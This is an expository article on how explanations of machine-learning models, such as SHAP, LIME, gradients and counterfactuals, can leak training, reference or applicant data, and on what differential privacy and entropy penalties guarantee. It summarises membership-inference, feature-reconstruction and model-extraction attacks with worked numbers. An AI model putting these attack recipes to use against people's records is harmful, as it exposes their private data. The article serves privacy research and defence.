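# Differential privacy and entropy penalties as limits on what model explanations disclose

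## What does an explanation report contain, and whose information can it disclose?

An explanation report is whatever the operator of a machine-learning model releases to explain the model's answers. Such models score loan applications, read medical scans and forecast household electricity use, and most are too complicated for anyone to see directly why they gave a particular answer. A report may list how much each input feature affected the answer, describe a change that would have reversed the decision, show similar records, or include a simplified copy of the model. Applicants use these reports to contest decisions, and auditors use them to catch models that rely on the wrong things.

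Explanation reports can also disclose information about people, because the model is trained on personal records and explanation software often consults other personal records while it works. Two approaches try to limit this. Differential privacy uses calibrated randomness to provably bound how much any one person's record can affect the output. A newer proposal, from 2025, adds an entropy penalty to training so that the model learns to spread importance evenly over its input features, in the hope that the resulting explanations disclose less.

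### Attributions, worked through on a loan

An attribution is a list of numbers, one per input feature, saying how much each feature contributed to one prediction. Take a lender that scores applicants with a simple formula, with income and debt in thousands of pounds:

score = 23 + income − 0.5 × debt + 0.5 × years at address − recent credit applications

These features average 40, 8, 6 and 2 among the lender's past customers, so an average applicant scores 60. For a linear model like this one, with independent features, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) computes each attribution as the feature's weight times the gap between the applicant's value and the average. Here are two imaginary applicants, Asha and Ben.

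| Feature | Weight | Average | Asha's value | Asha's attribution | Ben's value | Ben's attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (£ thousand) | 1 | 40 | 35 | −5 | 23 | −17 |
| Debt (£ thousand) | −0.5 | 8 | 18 | −5 | 6 | +1 |
| Years at address | 0.5 | 6 | 16 | +5 | 8 | +1 |
| Recent credit applications | −1 | 2 | 7 | −5 | 1 | +1 |

Ben's attributions add up to −14, so his score is 60 − 14 = 46. His low income accounts for nearly all of the drop. Asha's score of 50 is not due to any single feature.

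Few models in use are this simple. For the rest, Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, borrows a rule for sharing credit from game theory, the Shapley value. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain it with a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up that day. An employee's credit is the rise in profit when she joins a group of colleagues, averaged over every group she could join:

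φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here v(S) is the profit that group S makes without employee i, d is the number of employees, and the fraction sets how much each group counts in the average. In a model, features take the place of employees and the prediction takes the place of profit. Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so SHAP software fills the gap with values from other records, often the training set. These records are called reference data, and they matter for privacy because the attributions depend on them. The number of groups doubles with each added feature, so the software usually estimates the average or exploits the structure of a particular kind of model.

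*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which computes attributions without game theory. The software makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The coefficients of the linear model are the attributions. In the paper's example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and the doctor sees that sneezing and headache counted in favour of that prediction and the absence of fatigue counted against it.

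Input gradients take even less computation, because they need only one backward pass through the network. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) took the derivative of an image classifier's score with respect to each pixel. A large derivative means that a small change to that pixel changes the score a lot. For the lender's formula, the derivatives are the weights, so every applicant would receive the same four numbers: 1, −0.5, 0.5 and −1. These numbers explain the model very well, and they disclose all of it except the constant.

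A counterfactual is a sentence rather than a list. "You were denied a loan because your annual income was £30,000" is how Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, begin their standard example, and the counterfactual is that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. To find one, they search for an input x′ that makes the following quantity small:

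λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The squared term pulls the prediction f(x′) towards the desired result y′, and d keeps x′ close to the real applicant x. Raising λ step by step forces the prediction to the target. If the lender approves at 55 points, Ben's counterfactual could be an income of £32,000. Wachter and colleagues suggest scaling the distance by how much each feature typically varies across a dataset, so the counterfactual can also depend on reference data.

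Operators can also explain a model's output by showing actual records. *SoK* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2023), whose title stands for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey, describes example-based explanations that present influential training examples, nearest neighbours or prototypes. Such a report may contain somebody's training record, which the recipient can read without having to infer it.

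### Attribution entropy

Asha's attributions are flat and Ben's are concentrated, and attribution entropy puts a number on the difference. The recipe takes absolute values, scales them to sum to one, and computes the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a set of shares is:

pᵢ = |φᵢ| / (|φ₁| + … + |φ_d|)

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

All four of Asha's shares are 0.25, which gives H = 2 bits, the maximum for four features. Ben's shares are 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05. The large share contributes 0.199 bits and each small one 0.216, so H is about 0.848 bits.

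The entropy doesn't depend on the signs of the attributions, their overall size, or which feature has the large share. Multiplying every attribution by ten leaves it unchanged. Ben's entropy would also be the same if the −17 were on debt instead of income, and the +1 were on income.

Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Explainable AIoT Application via SHAP Entropy Regularization*, made attribution entropy part of the training objective. Their model forecasts household energy use from appliance readings, and an explanation of one forecast can expose when people cook or sleep. They assume that a model relies on a few features when it has memorised a record, so low entropy would indicate that the record was in the training set. An entropy penalty, a term in the training loss that pushes attribution entropy towards a chosen target, should then make explanations harder to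 tie to a person, although a rise in entropy does not by itself show that it does.

### Four things a report can disclose

Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 25 studies that attack models through explanations, write the explanation of a record x as

e(x) = φ(f_D, x; R)

where f_D is a model f with training data D, and R stands for whatever else the explanation software uses, reference data included. Each of these ingredients can leak, and the lender's formula is simple enough to show how.

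An explanation report can disclose information about the explained record, x. Anyone who knows that income has weight 1 and average 40 can work out Ben's income from his attribution of −17, since 40 − 17 = 23. This works even if Ben was never a customer and the training data contains nothing about him, so protecting the training set does not help him.

The averages leak information about the reference data, R. Suppose they come from 100 past customers, and one who earns £240,000 asks for their record to be deleted. Deleting it lowers the average income from 40 to just under 38 and raises every later applicant's income attribution by about 2. Someone who compares reports from before and after the deletion learns something about that customer. *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy* (2020) treats such an "explanation dataset" as needing separate protection, because the software reuses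 it for every new explanation.

An explanation report can also disclose information about the training records, D, though less directly. These records shaped the model's weights, and a flexible model can fit an unusual record so closely that it behaves differently near that record than elsewhere. An attribution measures the model's behaviour near a record, so it can reveal this difference.

Finally, explanation reports can disclose the model, f. If a stranger submits Asha's figures and then Ben's, income and its attribution both change by 12, so the weight on income is 1. The stranger can find the other three weights by the same subtraction. A model is mainly a trade secret rather than personal information, but the stranger can use a stolen copy to prepare attacks on people.

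### Who asks, whose record it is, and who attacks

A third applicant, Carla, receives a report with an income attribution of +8, and the stranger obtains it. The stranger already knows the weight and the average, and so concludes that Carla earns £48,000. Oksuz and colleagues ask anyone describing such an attack to name three roles: the caller, who requests an explanation; the data subject, whose record it explains; and the adversary, who is trying to learn something. The stranger was the caller for the two invented applications and the adversary throughout. Carla was the data subject and also the caller for her own report, which she requested legitimately. Limiting the number of queries per customer would not have protected her, because the stranger needed only two.

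How the adversary comes by an explanation matters just as much. Oksuz and colleagues found five routes in the literature:

1. Target-released: the adversary sends a query and the service returns an explanation with its prediction.
2. Attacker-derived: the service returns only predictions, and the adversary builds an explanation from them, for instance by training a substitute model and explaining that.
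3. Secondary disclosure: a report meant for someone else leaks, or its recipient shares it, or a thief takes it.
4. Privileged access: the adversary uses quantities that normally stay with the people who train and debug the model, such as a record's influence on the model's error for that same record.
5. Released global artifact: the operator publishes a simplified copy of the whole model, which stays open to attack for as long as the copy circulates.

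A defence can block one disclosure route without blocking others. Switching off the explanation feature stops target-released explanations but not attacker-derived ones. Strict access control over stored reports guards against some secondary disclosure, but not against disclosure through a copy of the model that is already public. The claim that an explanation is "privacy-preserving" is therefore too vague to assess until its author specifies which information is protected and against which disclosure route.

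### Membership inference and how to score it

The standard test for training records is membership inference, which means deciding whether the model's developer used a given record in training. Membership can be sensitive by itself. If every record in a dataset belongs to a patient with a certain disease, knowing that someone's record is in the dataset reveals their diagnosis.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, define membership inference as a game. A challenger trains a model on a random sample of records, then tosses a coin to decide whether to send the adversary a record from the training set or a fresh one from the same population. The adversary can query the model and must say where the record came from. A simple strategy is to answer "training set" whenever the model's error on the record is low, since training reduces the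 error on the records it uses. When the service also returns attributions, the adversary has more information to use, and Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, showed that gradient-based attributions leak membership.

Accuracy is a bad score for such an attack. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. The first is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random for everyone else. The second is right 50.05% of the time about any user. Both have the same average accuracy, but the second is practically useless, while the first exposes the users in that 0.1%.

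Carlini and colleagues tested the low-error strategy on an image classifier with 92% accuracy, and it guessed membership correctly 60% of the time. It was most confident that an image was a member when the error was lowest, but among the 1% of images with the lowest error it was right only 48% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Its above-chance average came from recognising non-members.

They recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a fixed, low false-positive rate, which is the share of members an attack identifies while misclassifying only, for example, 0.1% of non-members. Their classifier had 25,000 training images and 25,000 others, so a 0.1% rate allows 25 false positives. An attack with a true-positive rate of 5% at that setting would correctly identify 1,250 members, whereas the low-error strategy identified none. *LeakBoost* (2026), which presents a newer attack, still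 uses the true-positive rate at low false-positive rates as a primary measure. It treats the area under the whole curve, which averages the true-positive rate over all false-positive rates, as supplementary.

Even this score can miss a leak about one person, because it is computed across a population. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) illustrates this with a deliberately absurd "defence" that reveals whether one particular person is in the training set and protects everyone else perfectly. On a large enough dataset, this defence easily passes the test.

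### A guarantee and a heuristic

A low score in such a test shows only that one attack failed, and a different attack might still succeed. Aerni and colleagues re-examined five defences whose designers had relied on such tests, adapting the attack to each defence and targeting the most vulnerable records. They found that the earlier evaluations had underestimated the leakage by an order of magnitude.

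Differential privacy, by contrast, bounds the additional risk that a secret is disclosed, and the bound holds against every attack, including those not yet invented (*An information theorist's tour of differential privacy*, 2025). The guarantee covers only the data named in the proof, so a guarantee for the training records does not protect Ben's application.

An entropy penalty has no such proof. It is a heuristic, and at best it has held against the attacks tried so far. Flat attributions may imply a bound on disclosure that nobody has written down, or a penalty could be useful inside a method that already has a bound. But an auditor who wants to know whether low income led to the rejection of Ben's application needs to see the −17, and both noise and enforced flatness can blur it.

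## What have attacks recovered from explanations?

Researchers have used explanations to identify training records, to reconstruct the record being explained and to copy the model. It is harder to tell how much of this the explanation is responsible for, because an attacker who receives an explanation usually receives a prediction too, and predictions leak on their own. Oksuz and colleagues therefore define marginal leakage, which compares the same attacker with and without the explanation:

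marginal leakage = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q)

M is any score that is higher when the attacker A does better, such as the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate. The prediction is o, the explanation is e, K is what the attacker knows beforehand and Q is the number of queries allowed. Everything except e has to stay the same. If an attack is right 70% of the time with the explanation and 68% without it, the explanation contributed two percentage points. Few experiments change only the explanation, because researchers who propose a new attack tend to change the queries or the attack model at the same time.

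### Training records

Shokri and colleagues attacked input gradients with a single number. Given the attributions φ₁ … φ_d for a record, the attacker computes their variance,

Var(φ) = Σ (φᵢ − μ)²

where μ is their mean, and answers "member" if it falls below a threshold. The sum of the absolute attributions worked equally well, so what gives members away is that their attributions are small overall. Training pushes the model's decision boundary, where its answer changes, away from the training records. Small changes to a member therefore barely affect the prediction, and the gradient there is small. To choose the threshold, the attacker can train "shadow models" on similar data and see where their members and non-members fall. Three shadow models gave a nearly optimal threshold.

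The attack worked on Purchase-100, a set of shopping histories with 600 features, and on Texas-100, a set of hospital stays with 6,170 features. Both models had overfitted. The Purchase model's accuracy was 100% on training records and 75% on new ones, and the Texas model's was 98% on training records and 52% on new ones. The attack was no better than guessing on the Adult census data and on records of diabetic patients, where the models did about as well on new records as on training records. Overfitting alone was not enough for the attack to work. It failed on a classifier for the CIFAR-100 image collection that scored 97% on training images and 29% on new ones, because gradient variance differs greatly from one image to the next.

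Where the attack worked, how much the explanation added depended on what else the attacker knew. Shokri and colleagues also trained attack networks on combinations of the explanation, the prediction and the model's loss (its error on the record). The combinations did no better than the best single source, and the explanation added nothing detectable once the attacker knew the loss. The explanation matters more when a service returns it with only a label and withholds confidence scores.

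Liu and colleagues (2024) inferred whether CIFAR-100 images were in a model's training set by using explanations to plan further queries. According to Oksuz and colleagues, the attack ranks an image's pixels by importance, alters the most or least important regions, and tracks how the model's confidence falls. Confidence tends to fall differently for training images than for other images. Across seven explanation methods, the area under the curve (AUC) ranged from 0.915 to 0.931, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect attack. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the true-positive rate was 2.2 to 3.7%, or 22 to 37 times what guessing would achieve.

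Those figures show more than marginal leakage. Liu and colleagues also tested a version of their attack that divided each image into segments and altered them without using an explanation. It still improved substantially on older attacks, so part of the gain comes from the repeated queries.

Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues (2026), in *XposedMIA*, needed only one query per target record. They estimate how far the record lies from the decision boundary, and read the estimate straight off the explanation. For LIME, they use the distance from the record to the boundary of LIME's local linear model:

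d = |e·x + b − 0.5| / ‖e‖

where e holds the coefficients, b is the intercept and x is the record after scaling. Suppose the local model has two coefficients, 0.3 and 0.4, and gives an applicant a 0.9 chance of approval. The length of e is then 0.5, and the distance is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. With counterfactuals, the attacker simply measures how far the counterfactual is from the original record.

The attacker still needs some records whose membership is already known, perhaps from contributing to the training data, to learn which distances indicate membership. The main experiments on tabular data used 270 to 300 known members and as many non-members, but one of the counterfactual attacks did about as well with 30 of each. Members usually lay farther from the boundary. On the CIFAR-10 images, however, they needed larger changes under one counterfactual method and smaller changes under another,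 so the attacker also has to learn whether larger or smaller distances indicate membership.

The table gives the accuracy of these attacks on equal numbers of members and non-members, so random guessing would be 50% accurate. NICE, Wachter and Growing Spheres are three ways of generating counterfactuals. The label-only attack uses no explanation and predicts "member" whenever the model classifies the record correctly.

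| Dataset | Label only | LIME | NICE | Wachter | Growing Spheres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100 | 69.2% | 85.0% | 84.8% | 92.1% | 95.0% |
| Location | 66.1% | 71.0% | 74.0% | 79.5% | 80.2% |
| Texas-100 | 65.2% | 64.0% | 62.7% | 76.3% | 82.0% |
| Adult | – | – | 50.6% | 49.1% | 49.2% |

On Purchase-100, Growing Spheres beat the label-only attack, which doesn't use the explanation, by 26 points. On Texas-100, the LIME and NICE attacks did slightly worse than the label-only attack. On Adult, all three counterfactual attacks performed at chance, and the LIME distances of members and non-members overlapped too much to tell the groups apart. Failure to find an explanation also leaked information about membership. On Texas-100, Growing Spheres found a counterfactual for 96% of non-members but only 78% of members, because members tend to lie farther from the decision boundary and the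 search stops before reaching it.

The label-only attack is also a weak baseline. Hamdache and colleagues cite an earlier attack that probes the boundary with about 10,000 label queries per record and reached 87% on Purchase-100, 89% on Location and 80% on Texas-100. The explanation therefore mostly provides an attack that needs few queries and is hard to detect. Hamdache and colleagues report accuracy and AUC but no true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, so their results don't show how many people the attack could identify with confidence.

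Their LIME result overturns a conjecture by Shokri and colleagues that explanation methods which work by perturbing the input are not vulnerable. That conjecture followed a finding that the variance of LIME's coefficients revealed nothing about membership. But an attacker who computed a distance instead of a variance inferred membership from LIME explanations with 85% accuracy on Purchase-100. Computing the distance requires the intercept, which a report listing only attributions would leave out. In DeepLeak, a study of 15 explanation methods, properties such as sensitivity and sparsity predicted leakage better than the name of the method did.

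Other counterfactual attacks have also had uneven results. Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2023) also used the distance to the counterfactual. Oksuz and colleagues report that this attack reached an AUC of 0.679 on home-equity credit records, with a true-positive rate of 5.13% at a false-positive rate of 1%, but performed close to chance in several tests on Adult and diabetes data. Ezzeddine and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring marginal leakage by adding counterfactuals to an existing attack on a model of brain-wave recordings, which raised the attack's accuracy from 58% to 77%.

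Shokri and colleagues also tested example-based explanations, which showed the five training records with the most influence on a prediction. When they requested an explanation for a training record, it included that same record 21% of the time for Adult, 24% for a set of dog and fish photographs, and 63% for hospital patients. Unusual records were at greater risk. Birds made up 0.6% of the photographs, and 84% of the bird pictures appeared in their own explanations.

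Shokri and colleagues then tried to recover whole training sets by choosing queries on which the records they already had would have no influence. They recovered 1,790 of the 1,800 training photographs, but less than 5% of the census and hospital records. The number of records this method can recover depends on the number of features, and the photographs had 2,048 features while the other two datasets had little more than a hundred.

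### The explained record

The arithmetic the stranger used to work out Carla's income works for linear regression in general. According to Oksuz and colleagues, Toma and Kikuchi showed that exact Shapley values let an attacker reconstruct the whole record without error. But most models in use are not linear, and commercial services usually return estimates of the Shapley values.

Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022) showed in *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values* that estimated Shapley values can be enough to infer input features. They trained models on six public datasets and attacked the explanations produced by Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and IBM's explanation software. The attacker first sends their own queries to learn how the service's Shapley values relate to its inputs, then obtains a customer's report, which contains the Shapley values but not the customer's data.

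Noise from the estimation protects the customer only to the extent that it ruins the explanation. Luo and colleagues treat the Shapley value sᵢ of a feature xᵢ, and the error in estimating it, as normally distributed. The information that one carries about the other is then

I(xᵢ; sᵢ) = ½ log₂(σ_s² / σ_ε²)

where σ_s² is the variance of the reported Shapley values and σ_ε² is the variance of the estimation error. If the reported values vary 16 times as much as the error, the report carries 2 bits about the feature, roughly enough to place a person in the right quarter of the population. The information reaches zero only when the reported values are nothing but error. This is an average under a convenient assumption, and a particular customer could lose more.

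An attacker who has data resembling the customer's can train a small neural network to turn Shapley values back into inputs. On the Adult dataset, with every feature scaled between 0 and 1, the attack's average error was 0.077, compared with 0.193 for copying the features of a randomly drawn person. The same attack on LIME explanations had an error of 0.188, hardly better than the random draw.

An attacker without such data can send random inputs. To recover Carla's income, the attacker would collect the random applications whose income attribution was close to her +8 and average their incomes. If those incomes are too far apart, the attacker makes no estimate for that feature. With 100 queries to Google's service, this method estimated between 28% and 95% of the features, depending on the dataset and the model. The estimates were off by about 14% of the feature's range on average. Neural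 networks were generally more exposed than collections of decision trees because their output changes more smoothly.

Features that mattered more to the model were easier to recover. In one synthetic dataset, three features determined the answer and nine were noise. The reconstruction error was 0.041 to 0.058 for the three and 0.118 to 0.132 for the noise features. The attribution of a feature with a strong effect changes noticeably with its value, while that of an irrelevant feature stays near zero.

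Some obvious defences did little against the neural-network attack. Rounding each Shapley value to one of a few levels barely affected the attack's accuracy. Releasing only the Shapley values of the most important fifth of the features hid the other features, but the attacker recovered those in the top fifth slightly more accurately than the average feature. Dropout, a training technique that reduces overfitting and often membership leakage, made the reconstruction more accurate by smoothing the model.

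Comparing the attack with a random draw exaggerates what the explanation contributes. Guessing the median of each feature gives an average error no larger than that of a random draw, and usually smaller. Luo and colleagues also did not test an attacker who had the customer's prediction but no explanation, so the improvement from 0.193 to 0.077 does not measure how much the explanation leaks beyond the prediction.

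Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations*, tried to infer only two attributes of each person, race and sex. They trained neural networks on four datasets covering census incomes, reoffending among criminal defendants (COMPAS), law school grades and credit card applications. The attacker has a separate set of records that include race and sex, obtains the model's explanations for them, and trains a classifier to infer race or sex from the attributions. Duddu and Boutet ran the attack with race and sex among the model's inputs, and again after removing both from the inputs and the training data. Removing them may not hide them, because other features can act as proxies.

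They score the attack by F1, which combines the share of positive guesses that are right (precision) with the share of positive cases found (recall), and is 1 for a perfect attack. For comparison they quote an earlier attack, by Aalmoes and colleagues, that had the same set-up but used only the model's predictions. These are the scores for inferring race in COMPAS:

| | From explanations | From predictions |
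|---|---|---|
| Race and sex among the inputs | 0.95 to 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Race and sex withheld | 0.63 to 0.65 | 0.64 |

The explanation adds about 0.3 to the attack's score when race is among the inputs, but nothing when race is withheld. The other datasets also show no gain when the model does not use the sensitive feature. Averaged over all four datasets in that setting, the attack on explanations scored 0.83 for race and 0.77 for sex, and the attack on predictions scored 0.83 and 0.79. Duddu and Boutet conclude that explanations are the stronger attack surface in both settings, but their figures support this only when the model uses the sensitive feature.

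F1 can also make a poor attack look good. If 70% of people belong to one group, an attacker who assigns everyone to it has a precision of 0.70, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.82. On the credit card data, the attack on race had a precision of about 0.70 and an F1 of 0.79 to 0.81 whether or not the model used race, so the attack may have learned little beyond which group was larger.

### The model

An attacker can copy a model using very few of its gradients. Milli and colleagues (2019) showed that one gradient reveals every weight of a linear model, as it did for the lender's formula. For a network with one hidden layer of h units, they proved that, under certain assumptions, a number of gradient queries proportional to h log h is enough. An attacker who sees only labels needs a number that grows with h times the number of input features, so gradients help most when the model has many inputs.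 Oksuz and colleagues also report a test on handwritten digits in which a copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries for labels alone. This comparison comes close to measuring marginal leakage, in queries saved. For two larger image networks, gradients reduced the number of queries about tenfold.

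## What does differential privacy promise when an explanation is released?

Attacks on training and reference data work because changing one person's record changes the explanation. Differential privacy limits how much the explanation can change. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2006) applies this limit to the procedure that produces a release, so a single list of attributions can't itself be differentially private.

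### The definition

A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

In the lender's case, D is the records of its 100 past customers, whose average income goes into every applicant's attributions. D′ is the same records with one customer's replaced by somebody else's. M is software that adds random noise to the average and releases the result. S is any outcome, such as a released average above 45. The probabilities come only from the noise, because the records are fixed.

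The factor e^ε limits how much one record can multiply the probability of an outcome. With ε = 1, it is about 2.7. Suppose δ is zero and the average has a 10% chance of exceeding 45 without a certain customer's record. With the record, that chance is at most 27%. The inequality also holds with D and D′ swapped, so the chance can't fall below 3.7%. When ε is small, e^ε is close to 1 + ε, so ε = 0.1 allows a relative change of about 10%.

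The δ is an extra allowance for outcomes that break the e^ε limit. Software that publishes each customer's full record with probability δ satisfies the inequality even with ε = 0. With 100 customers and δ = 0.01, it would expose one customer's record on average. Dwork and colleagues reject this kind of "lottery" and say that δ should be much smaller than one divided by the number of records.

Some authors call two datasets neighbours when one has an extra record, and others call them neighbours when they differ in the contents of one record. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so a guarantee of ε for adding or removing a record may be only 2ε for replacing one.

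### How much noise

The noise has to hide the largest change that one record could cause, which is called the sensitivity. An average of uncapped incomes has unlimited sensitivity, because a single income could be high enough to move it by any amount. Suppose the lender counts incomes above £250,000 as £250,000. Replacing one of 100 records then moves the average by at most £250,000/100 = £2,500. This is the sensitivity, whatever the actual customers earn.

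The Laplace mechanism adds noise y with density

(1/2b) × e^(−|y|/b), where b = sensitivity / ε

Changing one record shifts the centre of this curve by at most the sensitivity, which changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^(sensitivity/b) = e^ε. The inequality follows with δ = 0. For ε = 0.5, the lender needs b = 5, which gives the noise a standard deviation of about £7,100. This is large for an average of £40,000, but with 10,000 customers the standard deviation would be only £71.

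The Gaussian mechanism adds normally distributed noise and needs a δ above zero. A standard setting for its standard deviation, valid for ε below 1, is

σ = sensitivity × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

For the lender's average, with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the Gaussian noise has a standard deviation σ of about £24,200, much larger than that of the Laplace noise. Gaussian noise has the advantage for long lists of numbers, because the Laplace mechanism measures a change in a list by the sum of the absolute changes, while the Gaussian mechanism uses straight-line distance. If one record could change each of the 6,170 attributions for a Texas hospital stay by 1, the sum would be 6,170 and the distance about 79, so Gaussian noise could have a standard deviation 23 times smaller than Laplace noise. Many deep-learning applications use Gaussian noise, including DP-SGD, as Watson (2026) notes in *From Statistical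 Disclosure Control to Fair AI*.

### Reusing, repeating and sharing

Post-processing lets the lender reuse a private result without any further privacy loss for the 100 customers. Suppose the noisy average is 43. Ben's income attribution is then 23 − 43 = −20, and the lender can compute any number of other attributions from the same 43. This assumes that the lender did not also use the 100 customers' records to set the formula's weights.

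Composition applies when the software uses the data again. If it drew fresh noise for each report, an attacker could average many reports to cancel most of the noise. The privacy losses therefore add up, so 20 reports at ε = 0.5 have a total ε of 10. Dwork and colleagues prove that this total holds even if the attacker chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers. *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy* therefore applies the inequality to the whole sequence of explanations an attacker collects. No other method avoids the underlying problem, because "overly accurate answers to too many questions will destroy privacy" (Dwork and Roth, 2014, *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*).

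Group privacy extends a weaker guarantee to several people. If all four members of a family are past customers and ε is 0.5, their joint ε is 2, so their records can multiply the probability of an outcome by up to 7.4.

### Exact explanations have no guarantee

The lender's original reports used the exact average. When the customer earning £240,000 asked for deletion, Asha's income attribution moved from −5 to about −3. Let S contain only the output −5. Its probability is 1 with the customer's record and 0 without it, so the inequality becomes

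1 ≤ e^ε × 0 + δ

No finite ε satisfies this unless δ is at least 1, and with a δ of 1 the lender could publish every record. The same argument applies to any deterministic release that differs on even one pair of neighbouring datasets.

Rounding the average does not make its release differentially private. If the lender rounds to the nearest ten, replacing one record usually leaves the released figure at 40. But if the exact average is 44.9, replacing one record can raise it to 45.1, and the released figure jumps from 40 to 50. This violates the inequality, which must hold for every pair of datasets that differ in one record. If no such pair produced different outputs, the lender could replace the records one at a time until none of the original customers remained, and the output would never change. A deterministic release can therefore be differentially private only if its output is the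 same for every dataset.

Randomness alone doesn't make an explanation differentially private. LIME explanations vary between runs, but LIME does not calibrate this variation to any sensitivity. If noise is added during training instead, even an exact attribution can inherit a guarantee for the training records, because the attribution is post-processing.

### The limit on membership inference

An attacker who reads a report and answers "member" or "non-member" has in effect chosen a set S of reports that lead to the answer "member". If the target's record is in D and not in D′, then Pr[M(D) ∈ S] is the attack's true-positive rate and Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] is its false-positive rate. Substituting them into the definition gives

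true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

*On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Kulynych and Honkela, 2026) uses this inequality, together with the version that swaps the two rates, as its definition of differential privacy. The attacker knows how the software works and has every record except the target's. The limit holds however much computing power the attacker uses.

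The table shows the limit on the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and the highest possible precision when half of the candidates are members. Both columns assume δ is zero. A δ of 0.00001 would add only 0.001 percentage points to the true-positive rates.

| ε | Highest true-positive rate | Highest precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 0.16% | 62% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 73% |
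| 2 | 0.74% | 88% |
| 2.3 | 1.0% | 91% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 95% |
| 5 | 15% | 99.3% |
| 7 | no useful limit | 99.9% |

The attack by Liu and colleagues on CIFAR-100 classifiers identified 2.2 to 3.7% of members at this false-positive rate. A guarantee with ε = 3 and a small δ would have ruled out that result. At ε = 7 the formula gives an upper limit of 110%, so it doesn't rule out any attack.

A large ε can still come with real protection, because ε and δ only summarize what the noise does. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) examines an image classifier trained with ε = 8 and δ = 0.00001. At a false-positive rate of 10%, those two numbers allow for an attack that finds nearly every member of the training set. A full analysis of the noise shows that no attack can find more than 61% at that rate. For simple Gaussian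 noise with the same ε and δ, the paper's method gives a limit of about 8% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

Comparing two values of ε can also mislead if δ differs. Gomez and colleagues calculate that Gaussian noise with ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁹ is more private than Gaussian noise with ε = 6 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

The same arithmetic limits attacks that try to recover the contents of a protected record. If an attacker would guess somebody's secret correctly 0.1% of the time without the release, then with the release and ε = 1 they would guess it correctly at most about 0.27% of the time.

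### Whose record may change

These limits apply to a person only after the guarantee specifies which datasets count as neighbours. For an explanation report, the record that differs between neighbours could be one of three kinds.

If neighbouring datasets differ in one training record, M has to include both training the model and producing the explanation. The guarantee then protects the people whose records were used for training, but not the 100 customers behind the averages, unless their records were used too.

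If the datasets differ in one reference record, the guarantee protects those 100 customers but not the training records. A customer whose record is used both for training and as a reference has a total ε equal to the sum of the ε values for the two uses.

To protect Ben's own application, the inequality must hold when the explained record changes. This is local differential privacy, in which software randomises each person's data separately. The classic example is randomised response, which social scientists use to ask about embarrassing behaviour. Each person gives the true yes-or-no answer with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and the opposite answer otherwise. With ε = 1, about 73% of the answers are true. Nobody can be sure of any one person's true answer, but a researcher can correct for the false answers and estimate how many people's true answer is yes.

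An explanation of one application concerns a single person, so there is no total to estimate. Local differential privacy requires Asha's data and Ben's data to produce any report with similar probability, but the purpose of a report is to show how their cases differ. Ben's income attribution is his income minus 40, in thousands of pounds. If incomes range from 0 to £250,000, its sensitivity is 250, compared with 2.5 for the average. At ε = 0.5, the Laplace noise would have a standard deviation of about £707,000, and Ben would learn nothing from his attribution of −17. Ben already knows his own income, so this noise would be useful only in copies that other people might see.

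The definition of neighbours must also specify how much of a person's data can change at once. Under *event-level privacy*, as defined by the US standards agency NIST, neighbouring datasets differ in one event, such as a single transaction. If a model of household electricity use is trained on hourly readings with ε = 0.1 for each reading, then by group privacy a household's ε is 2.4 for one day of readings and 72 for thirty days. The guarantee could hide whether someone boiled a kettle at seven o'clock without usefully limiting what the model discloses about the household's habits. NIST warned in its 2023 draft guidelines that two guarantees with the same ε and δ are not directly comparable if they protect different units.

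### What no choice of neighbour covers

Differential privacy permits a release to disclose facts about the population. Dwork and colleagues imagine an attacker who knows that Alice smokes and learns from a medical study that smoking is linked to lung disease. The attacker now thinks Alice is probably at high risk, and would have thought so even if she had stayed out of the study. Duddu and Boutet withheld race from a model and then inferred applicants' race from features that correlate with it. That inference also relies on facts about the population, so a guarantee for the training records does not prevent it.

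Differential privacy doesn't keep the model confidential either. A lender that trains its formula with differential privacy can publish all the weights without weakening the guarantee. Someone who copies the model through its explanations learns no more about the training records than the guarantee allows, but can still use the copy to work out Carla's income from her report.

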